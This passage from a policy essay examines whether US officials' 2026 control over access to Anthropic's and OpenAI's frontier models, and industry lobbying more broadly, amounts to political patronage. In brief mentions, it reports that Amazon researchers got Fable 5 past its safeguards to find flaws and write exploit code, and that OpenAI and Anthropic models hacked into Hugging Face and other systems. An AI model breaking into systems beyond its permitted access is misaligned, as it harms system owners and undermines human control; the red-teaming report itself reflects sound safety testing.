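Within weeks, officials were trying to influence the list. Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. At the end of April, an administration official said the White House opposed this, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". The spokesperson also said the two sides were still discussing additional users.

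Anthropic went ahead with the expansion on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. It added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had objected to, in more than 15 countries. The objection may have delayed the expansion but did not keep the list small.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some of the company's criteria for choosing new partners. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are sensible reasons to choose a power company or a software supplier, but many organisations could meet the criteria, so Anthropic still had plenty of discretion.

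### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

On the day Anthropic expanded its list, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models have hacking abilities that call for review. The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government such a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

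The length of the review was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, had pressed for this because he thought licensing would lead to "regulatory capture" by the biggest developers, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the events of 12 June. Stigler made a similar argument in 1971.

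Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use either version, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

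Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, though the letter had not required it to cut off American users. Lutnick's power over Americans' access depended on this limitation, and a developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving them.

Accounts of what prompted the letter differ. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had earlier rejected a request to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's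 Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed the restrictions to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that controls exports, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said the letter had not gone through review by other departments, because a private notice of this kind did not need it (S&P Global, 2026).

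On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", including more than 100 American institutions, to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and on 30 June he withdrew them altogether.

### Approval of OpenAI's customers

OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, but officials restricted its next model too. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

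The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. In public, the company said more mildly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and that the company agreed to it because it seemed the best route to a wide release.

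OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that the June order bars compulsory licensing and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

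The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department use a different power against Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Axios had reported in May, before the order and the letter, that developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

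### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Later that week CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Gold Eagle would decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer choose their own partners, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* pointed out.

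The public documents do not support so large a role. The White House (2026) announcement describes a system for receiving reports of flaws, checking them and getting them fixed, with no role in choosing a developer's customers. The order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections. Quartz reported that the White House denied that the government approves releases at all. Officials did vet customers in June, but CNBC's account of Gold Eagle remains an allegation from an anonymous source.

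### The case for control and the objections to it

The national-security case for limiting access is strong. By early June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Criminals or a hostile government could use the same ability to break into the same systems, so it makes sense to let defenders go first. An official told Axios in June that Anthropic's new model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models.

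Most of the objections concerned how the government used its control. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected that the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. Altman accepted extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," in a post quoted in Fatimah (2026), *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

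Sacks worried that controls would hold back American companies while foreign ones caught up. He wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The model matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test.

Members of Congress objected to the use of private letters. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, said the government was increasingly making policy through letters to individual companies, when it should use transparent rules that apply to all. Kessler expected more rules on model releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

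### What outsiders know about the choices

The administration did not explain how it vetted the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and a source told Reuters that many were among the 500 largest American companies. Officials could plausibly have chosen this group for security reasons, but its members also have plenty of influence in Washington. Without a list of the organisations that officials approved and rejected, outsiders cannot tell whether security or influence mattered more.

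The permanent rules are also secret. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration said it did not plan to publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

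Some of the contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers might benefit from avoiding a review, or might lose customers who prefer a model the government has checked. The list of trusted partners is also secret.

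A secret framework favours the companies that have seen it, since they can prepare a model for review while their rivals have to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right made a similar argument in a letter asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials could still publish the rules on who may apply and how to appeal, even if they have good reason to hide the exact tests from hostile governments.

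If the government's testing centre had published its results, the public could have checked these decisions by comparing the risk of each model with the restrictions officials placed on it. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and a Republican senator, Ted Budd, wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. Budd (2026) praised the centre's published work on the weaknesses of Chinese models and asked officials to let it publish where possible.

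The centre did stop publishing, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirmed in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

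Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has. Others thought that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, because it has no permanent director and its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But if its staff answer to the same officials who bargain with developers over releases, outsiders have less reason to trust its results, especially when they can't read them.

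### Discretion when no return is visible

In June 2026, officials used wide discretion and followed unpublished rules. Discretion makes patronage possible, but Hicken's definition also requires that the benefit depend on political support. Police officers can decide which speeding drivers to stop without demanding anything from the drivers they let go. Secrecy makes patronage easier to hide, but it doesn't show that officials asked for anything in return.

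Officials could have treated two groups as clients. One is the companies that wanted to use the models. If officials chose companies partly for their political support, the developer would have delivered the favour on the officials' behalf, much as a broker does. No public evidence suggests that officials chose companies this way. Any favour would also have been brief, since the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks. A head start on one model would win little loyalty, though officials could offer another with each new model.

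The developers are the other possible clients. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick's department lifted the requirement in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked, in more than 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing capacity.

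This looks more like patronage than anything about the one-dollar licences. Lutnick controlled something Anthropic badly needed, and his warning that he might change the terms gave the company a reason to keep cooperating. He also had authority over the export-licensing office and the testing centre, so he could have traded a licence for early access without a go-between.

Still, Anthropic's known commitments concerned security and research, and it announced them publicly. An inspector who lets a factory reopen once it has fitted a filter has made a conditional bargain, but we wouldn't normally call the inspector a patron. Anthropic's promises of staff and computing capacity did go beyond fixing the reported fault, as if the factory had offered to equip the inspector's laboratory. But the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and would probably have provided some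 of this help anyway. The case for patronage would be much stronger with evidence that Lutnick had asked the company to praise the president or drop its support for AI regulation.

OpenAI's treatment is evidence that officials were not simply rewarding loyalty. OpenAI had taken the Pentagon contract after Anthropic's refusal, but officials still restricted its model. They did treat OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, which received a legal order rather than a request. If the official who spoke to Axios was right that Anthropic had already turned down a request to pause, that refusal explains the difference at least as well as politics does.

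Officials can also benefit from this kind of power without receiving anything from a company. Lutnick was reportedly out of favour in the White House before the letter, but afterwards a senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem" and "doing a great job" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*). The same article describes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, clashing over the response to AI. An official in such a clash might want control over access simply because it brings influence over colleagues.

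### Who held the stronger position

| Period in 2026 | What the developer could refuse | What officials could refuse or impose | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Use of Mythos, which agencies wanted | Little beyond their goodwill | Anthropic |
| End of April to 2 June | Use of Mythos, including by new partners | Their agreement to a longer list, which no known rule required | Anthropic, though it negotiated first |
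| 12 to 30 June | Cooperation on safeguards and testing | A licence, without which Anthropic shut both models down | Officials, by a wide margin |
| 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI's consent to a limited preview | An order like the one Anthropic had received | Officials |
| From mid-July | Early access to the next model | New export controls, and sight of the secret framework | Probably officials |

Anthropic's advantage in April came from having a model that nobody else could supply, and it did not last long. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. On 26 June, less than three months after Mythos launched, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with the first version of Mythos on one test of hacking ability, while using about a third as much text. Anthropic had a newer version by then, but agencies could increasingly turn to other suppliers.

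Officials' power did not depend on which American company was ahead, because they could send a similar letter to any of them. But export controls do not let them restrict a Chinese company's model in the same way. If Chinese models keep improving, American permission will matter less to customers abroad. The officials will eventually leave office, although their successors could inherit the same powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order and letter as part of a broader shift in which decisions about access move out of open politics as governments treat AI as a security matter.

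Officials may no longer control every customer list. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Existing Glasswing partners were to move into it. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention government approval of applicants. If the company admits every team that meets published requirements, access will become a programmatic benefit, which neither Anthropic nor an official could easily use as a favour.

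## What else could explain why officials favour AI companies?

AI companies have won contracts, faster security checks and a federal plan that adopts many of their requests, but nobody has shown that officials gave them any of this in return for political support. Officials may instead already agree with a company and welcome its help, or rely on it for information. They may admire the people who run it, hope to work there one day, or need money for an election. Any of these could make regulation more favourable to the industry, and most would not require a bargain that either side had to enforce.

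### What experts and reporters have noticed

In interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues showed AI policy experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table lists some of the main ones and the number of interviews, out of 17, in which experts raised each.

| Channel | What the industry does | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
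| Advocacy | Lobbies officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds facts, or releases only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' regard for its experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, or honours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
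| Information overload | Sends officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |

Donations and gifts, the channel closest to patronage, were among the channels the experts named least often. But the experts spoke more than a year before the one-dollar licences and two years before Anthropic restricted Mythos. The sample was not random, and none of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also didn't have to show that a channel they named had changed any policy, so the counts are a guide to what well-informed people worried about.

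Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of influence, from private meetings to threats to leave a country, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kind, apart from efforts to frame the public debate, was companies breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read. The team had collected 25 for its own discussions of capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Two people coded each article separately. Before they compared notes, their codes matched completely on 21 articles and did not overlap at all on 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

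Reporters can also describe only what has come to light, which seriously limits any attempt to count private favours. One of the 27 patterns is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue, which would include an official who sincerely agreed with it. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry had caused the agreement. Birhane and colleagues accept that their counts cannot show what effect any of these patterns had on regulation.

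### Help for officials who already agree

Lobbying raises the same puzzle as vote buying. A legislator can accept a donation and then vote against the donor, and no court will enforce the bargain. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, review other scholars' solutions, such as repeated dealings, reputation, and payments both before and after a vote. They doubt that these explain much, because the sums are so small. They cite Thomas Stratmann's study of two US farm bills, which concluded that farm groups won votes by giving an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Trading money for votes also doesn't easily explain why groups give most to legislators who already agree with them, or why legislators readily meet think tanks and charities that have no money to offer.

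Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists do some of a legislator's work. To change a policy, a legislator has to draft amendments, negotiate and make speeches, with a small staff and many other issues to handle. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, drafts and information about how other members are likely to vote. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy. It doesn't change legislators' opinions, but it lets them do more to advance the ones they already hold.

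The model predicts that lobbyists will favour strong allies over weak ones, because an office that already spends more of its time on an issue will put more of any help towards it. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it research that saves 10 hours. If the office's priorities stay the same, it divides the equivalent of 110 hours in the same proportions, with 22 for AI and 88 for everything else, so the lobbyist gains 2 hours of work on AI. If the office had already been spending 60 hours on AI, the lobbyist would have gained 6.

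Lobbyists can get more work done on their issue by making their help depend on the office's own effort, as a matching grant does. If a lobbyist adds an hour for each hour that the first office spends on AI, the office's usual 20 hours produce 40 hours of work. The office may also move staff from other issues to get more of the match. This is a sort of condition, but it concerns how hard the legislator works for a goal the lobbyist shares.

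Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies, particularly committee leaders, who can get more done with the same effort. They expect lobbyists to approach the undecided only rarely and to leave opponents alone, since lobbyists have no practical way to take resources away from an opponent. This kind of lobbying is closer to Nichter's turnout buying than to Stokes's vote buying, because the help goes to people who are already on the giver's side.

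Some of the help AI companies give fits this account well. One expert told Wei and colleagues that government can fill some roles only with outside funding, and that companies can help pay for them. Some of these roles are for staff with technical training. Another expert thought such staff sometimes make a congressional office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, the help also changes what the office wants, which goes beyond Hall and Deardorff's basic model. The engineers Anthropic reportedly sent to the National Security Agency look more like a plain subsidy, because the agency already wanted to use Mythos.

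A subsidy can still tilt policy, because an industry can afford to help more allies than its critics can. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, gives companies' total spending on federal lobbying from 2020 to mid-August 2025, using figures from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles data on money in politics.

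| Company | Federal lobbying, 2020 to August 2025 | Bills lobbied on in 2024 | Of these, bills with AI or a related term in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $90.9 million | 43 | 11 |
| Amazon | $84.5 million | 108 | 7 |
| Google | $58.2 million | 103 | 22 |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | 126 | 30 |
| Palantir | $17.3 million | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | $2.6 million | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia | $2.2 million | 1 | 1 |
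| Anthropic | $1.4 million | 4 | 4 |

The companies that spent the most were mainly lobbying about other things, so their totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI. The totals also don't show whether companies lobby their allies, as Hall and Deardorff predict, because American lobbyists have to disclose which chamber of Congress or which agency they contacted, but not which legislators.

### Too much information, or too little

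US agencies have to consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how long or technical a comment can be. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this lets well-funded groups gain control of a rule through volume, without having to persuade anyone. They send letters, memos, formal comments and petitions until the agency's staff can't keep up and poorer groups drop out.

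Wagner calls this information capture. It differs from patronage, in which an official chooses to favour the company, because it can defeat officials who are determined to resist. It can happen even when the company is just being thorough and has no wish to manipulate anyone.

Officials can also have too little information of their own. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) quotes the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who describes an agency that acts in good faith but depends on firms for facts it cannot check. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed saw this as a much greater danger in AI than information overload. Companies' control over what officials learn came up in nine interviews, and overload in only one. The examples included OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' secrecy about their training data.

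Officials' dependence on a developer for information can turn into patronage. This happens when the developer briefs officials who have been helpful and ignores those who have criticised it, which makes the information a conditional favour. If the developer tells all officials equally little, they depend on it without being its clients.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the argument about information capture. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals, though their comments would have been expected to be full of technical evidence if companies were overwhelming regulators with it. In comments of equal length, universities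 and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture through public comments alone. They also found that trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that companies did. The associations may be supplying the evidence on their members' behalf.

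The study weakens Wagner's argument less than it first appears to. Wagner's complaint is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume between groups. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Counting citations also misses phone calls and private briefings, where nobody else is present to dispute what a company says.

### Shared outlook and status

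Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, US banking regulators often gave banks what they wanted. In 2003 one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed to override more state laws that applied to national banks. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan. The office made some changes but kept the central idea. Kwak thinks the usual explanations, in which regulators pursue their own material interest, are incomplete. Many regulators seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public.

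Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the process that produced this belief. According to ProMarket, he identified three routes by which it happens, with regulators more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, consider higher in status, or know socially. A company can benefit from this without ever having done the regulator a favour.

Wei and colleagues found some evidence that status influences officials. An expert at a European think tank said that elected officials like to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". Another expert described executives who dismiss outside critics as old and out of date, and who claim that people who build AI systems aren't afraid of the technology. Friendship also matters for at least some companies. One expert attributed an executive's large role in policy debates partly to how many people he knew and how personable he was.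 But no interviewee suggested that regulators had come to see themselves as part of the AI industry, as Kwak thinks happened in finance.

Pete Hegseth praised Claude and then blacklisted Anthropic, so officials can think highly of a company and still treat it badly. Cultural capture might explain why officials listened to Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why they punished it.

Kwak admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the theory is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough, and because data on regulators' social lives is scarce. He also doubts whether anyone can show that financial deregulation as a whole was against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. The same doubt applies to AI. An official who wants one national rule instead of fifty state ones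 may have absorbed the industry's outlook, or may have reached the same answer by thinking about the problem.

### Jobs after office

Officials who expect to work in an industry have a reason not to annoy it. AI companies are a strong draw because they pay far more than the government and need people who understand policy. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after". The experts disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, though several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

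They gave two examples of people who had already moved from government to industry. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, Cédric O, a former senior official known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the articles they examined: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official owned a stake in a company while in office.

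These cases mainly show what companies gain from former officials who join them. They don't show that anyone in office treated a company leniently in the hope of a job, and Cédric O's reputation as a critic suggests that he didn't. The hope of a job might even make officials stricter. Ambitious officials might benefit from writing complicated rules, because a company has more use for someone who understands such a rule than for someone who prevented it from being written.

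Companies seldom need to promise officials jobs, because officials can see that the industry hires people like them. This may make officials lenient towards every company in the industry, including those that have never spoken to them.

### Money for elections

Campaign money differs from privileged access to a model. It helps politicians reach voters, but is of little direct use to procurement officers or model testers, who don't stand for election.

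The best evidence that money buys attention comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that they would be meeting donors, and told the rest only that they would be meeting constituents. Among the offices told about the donations, 12.5 percent had a member of Congress or a chief of staff take part in a meeting, compared with 2.4 percent of the others.

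Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference probably wasn't due to friendlier politicians attracting more donors. But the percentages represent only a few meetings, and the experiment measured who got to speak to a senior person, not what the politician did afterwards. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, a meeting with a donor who already agreed with the politician might change very little.

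AI companies and their investors now spend far more than those local donors. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

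A threat to spend against a politician may work even if no money is spent, which makes its effect hard to measure. The threat is weaker when opposing groups both spend, because a candidate who loses one group's support may gain the other's. Spending on both sides also means that the AI industry is not always united in what it wants from officials, although most theories of capture assume it is.

### Company requests and the AI Action Plan

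The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. The government asked for public comments in February, and Dinesh compared seven companies' requests with the finished plan. Several requests matched it closely. Companies complained about conflicting state laws, and the plan proposed to steer federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. OpenAI asked for exclusions from environmental review and Meta for a nationwide permit for data centres, and the plan took up both ideas. It also encouraged open models, which only Meta, among the seven companies, had made a priority.

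Google, OpenAI and Meta had all asked for looser export controls, but the plan called for stronger enforcement. Dinesh takes this as a sign that national security limits the industry's influence.

Dinesh argues that the matches can't be coincidence, partly because agencies are legally required to consider comments. That requirement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it applies to binding rules and the plan was a policy document. Even with binding rules, agencies often acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

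The administration may also have wanted these policies already. It was openly hostile to regulation when it asked for comments, and companies had reason to request things they might get. To estimate the industry's influence, a researcher would need to know how many of the companies' requests the plan left out, and how often it included equally specific requests from universities or unions.

The subsidy explanation fits the detailed matches best. Officials who wanted to build data centres quickly would have welcomed a company's list of the permits obstructing them. A shared outlook could explain the broader agreement about state laws. The comparison does not particularly support patronage, which predicts that companies that had done officials favours would get more of what they asked for than companies that had not. Dinesh did not compare these two groups.

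### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict will happen when circumstances change. The predictions below follow from each explanation's logic, with patronage included for comparison.

| Explanation | The company stops giving | New officials take over | A rival offers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patronage | Officials withdraw their support | The company needs a new bargain | Officials switch sides or raise their price |
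| Legislative subsidy | Officials keep their views but do less about them | The company helps whichever newcomers agree with it | Officials accept help from anyone who shares their aims |
| Information capture | Staff and poorer groups can catch up | Little changes, because the newcomers face the same pile | A rival with opposing interests can balance the record, but adds to the pile |
| Dependence on information | Officials know less and may decide badly | Little changes until the agency has its own experts | Officials can check one source against another |
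| Cultural capture | Little changes | Policy shifts if the newcomers have different backgrounds and friends | Little changes, unless the rival has higher status |
| Revolving door | Officials grow less lenient once the company stops hiring them | It depends on whether the newcomers want industry jobs | Officials lean towards the likelier employer |
| Electoral money | Politicians pay less attention, while agency staff carry on as before | Donors have to win over the new politicians | Politicians court the larger donor |

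No published study seems to have tested any of these predictions directly in AI. Tran and colleagues tested whether business comments carry more evidence than others. That is relevant to information capture, but it doesn't show what happens when the comments stop. Kalla and Broockman tested whether offices respond to donors, but they did not study AI or compare rival donors.

The arrival of new officials in January 2025 provides a rough test of these explanations. Federal policy turned sharply against regulation, although the leading AI companies were mostly the same. If officials had simply depended on those companies for information, policy should have changed less. The officials' own beliefs evidently mattered, which fits both legislative subsidy and cultural capture. But the companies also changed what they asked for, and more of them were spending money on politics, so the officials'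 beliefs may not explain the whole shift.

The end of the one-dollar licences would allow a better test of what happens when a company stops giving. If the licences earned goodwill, officials' goodwill towards OpenAI and Anthropic, which now charge for use, should have fallen more than their goodwill towards Google, which has kept its low price. Nobody has yet published this comparison, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon would make the result for Anthropic hard to interpret.

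An agency could accept all the licences and never had to choose whom to support, so they can't show what happens when a rival offers more. Testing that would require a favour that an official could accept from only one company.

Patronage and legislative subsidy would be easiest to tell apart in Congress, where votes and bills are on the record. Suppose a company stops paying for a technical adviser in the office of a senator who has supported it. If the payment was a subsidy, the senator should introduce fewer amendments on AI but keep voting the same way. If it was patronage, the votes should change too.

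## Where does the comparison with votes break down?

A senator's votes are on the public record, which removes one obstacle to patronage, the secret ballot that makes Argentine voters hard to hold to a bargain. But officials also differ from voters in ways that make the exchange harder.

| Question | Voter | Official | Effect on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the giver see the act? | Seldom | Often | Easier |
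| Can anyone tell whether the favour caused it? | Seldom | Seldom | Harder to price, but easier to hide |
| How long will the two sides deal with each other? | Often for decades | Often for a few years | Harder |
| Can the recipient hurt the giver? | Hardly | Yes | Harder for a developer to enforce, easier for an official to demand |
| How many people must the giver win over? | Thousands, most of them replaceable | Sometimes one | Simpler to arrange, but the one official can charge more |
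| Whose decision is it? | The voter's own | The public's | Harder, if the official has scruples or fears prosecution |

### What the giver can see

Developers can monitor officials who sign decisions more easily than those who only advise. A company that applies for an export licence knows whether it got one, but it knows much less about what each official advised. If a safety review takes six months, the developer can't easily tell which of five reviewers asked for more tests, and any of them can claim to have argued for speed.

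Even a recorded vote may not show whether a member was willing to support a bill. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, quote Illinois state senator Judy Topinka as saying that party leaders often arrange which members will supply a bare majority, so that those in closely fought districts don't have to vote for the bill. After Congress approved the Gulf war in 1991, Representative Robert Torricelli reported that ten more Democrats would have voted for it if President Bush had needed them. A donor who looked only at the record would have counted those ten as opponents.

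### Whether the favour made a difference

Suppose a developer gives an agency early access to a model and the agency then approves the developer's application. The developer can see the approval, but not whether the agency would have granted it without the early access. Better monitoring doesn't solve this attribution problem.

Uncertainty about whether an official would have sided with a company anyway lowers what a sensible company will spend on a favour to that official. If an approval is worth $10 million and has an 80 percent chance of coming without any favour, the favour can add at most $2 million in expected value. The uncertainty also protects both sides from investigators, because an official who has repaid a favour can always claim to have agreed with the company.

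Researchers who study donations to the US Congress face this problem too. Interest groups give to members who vote their way, but they may be buying votes or just supporting people who already agree with them. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, tried to distinguish the two by studying members' last terms. A retiring member has little to lose by offending donors, so their votes should move away from the donors' wishes if they were bought and stay the same if they were sincere.

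They studied 661 members of the House of Representatives who served between 1977 and 1990. Donations collapsed when members retired. Those who had been receiving money from labour unions' political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, got 84 percent less of it in their final term. Yet retiring members' votes hardly changed. The Institute for Free Speech (IFS), which campaigns against limits on political spending, summarises the result as a strong rejection of the idea that contributions buy votes. The test is good but imperfect, because retiring members could still collect some money early in their last term, and a politician who has voted one way for years may find it embarrassing to switch.

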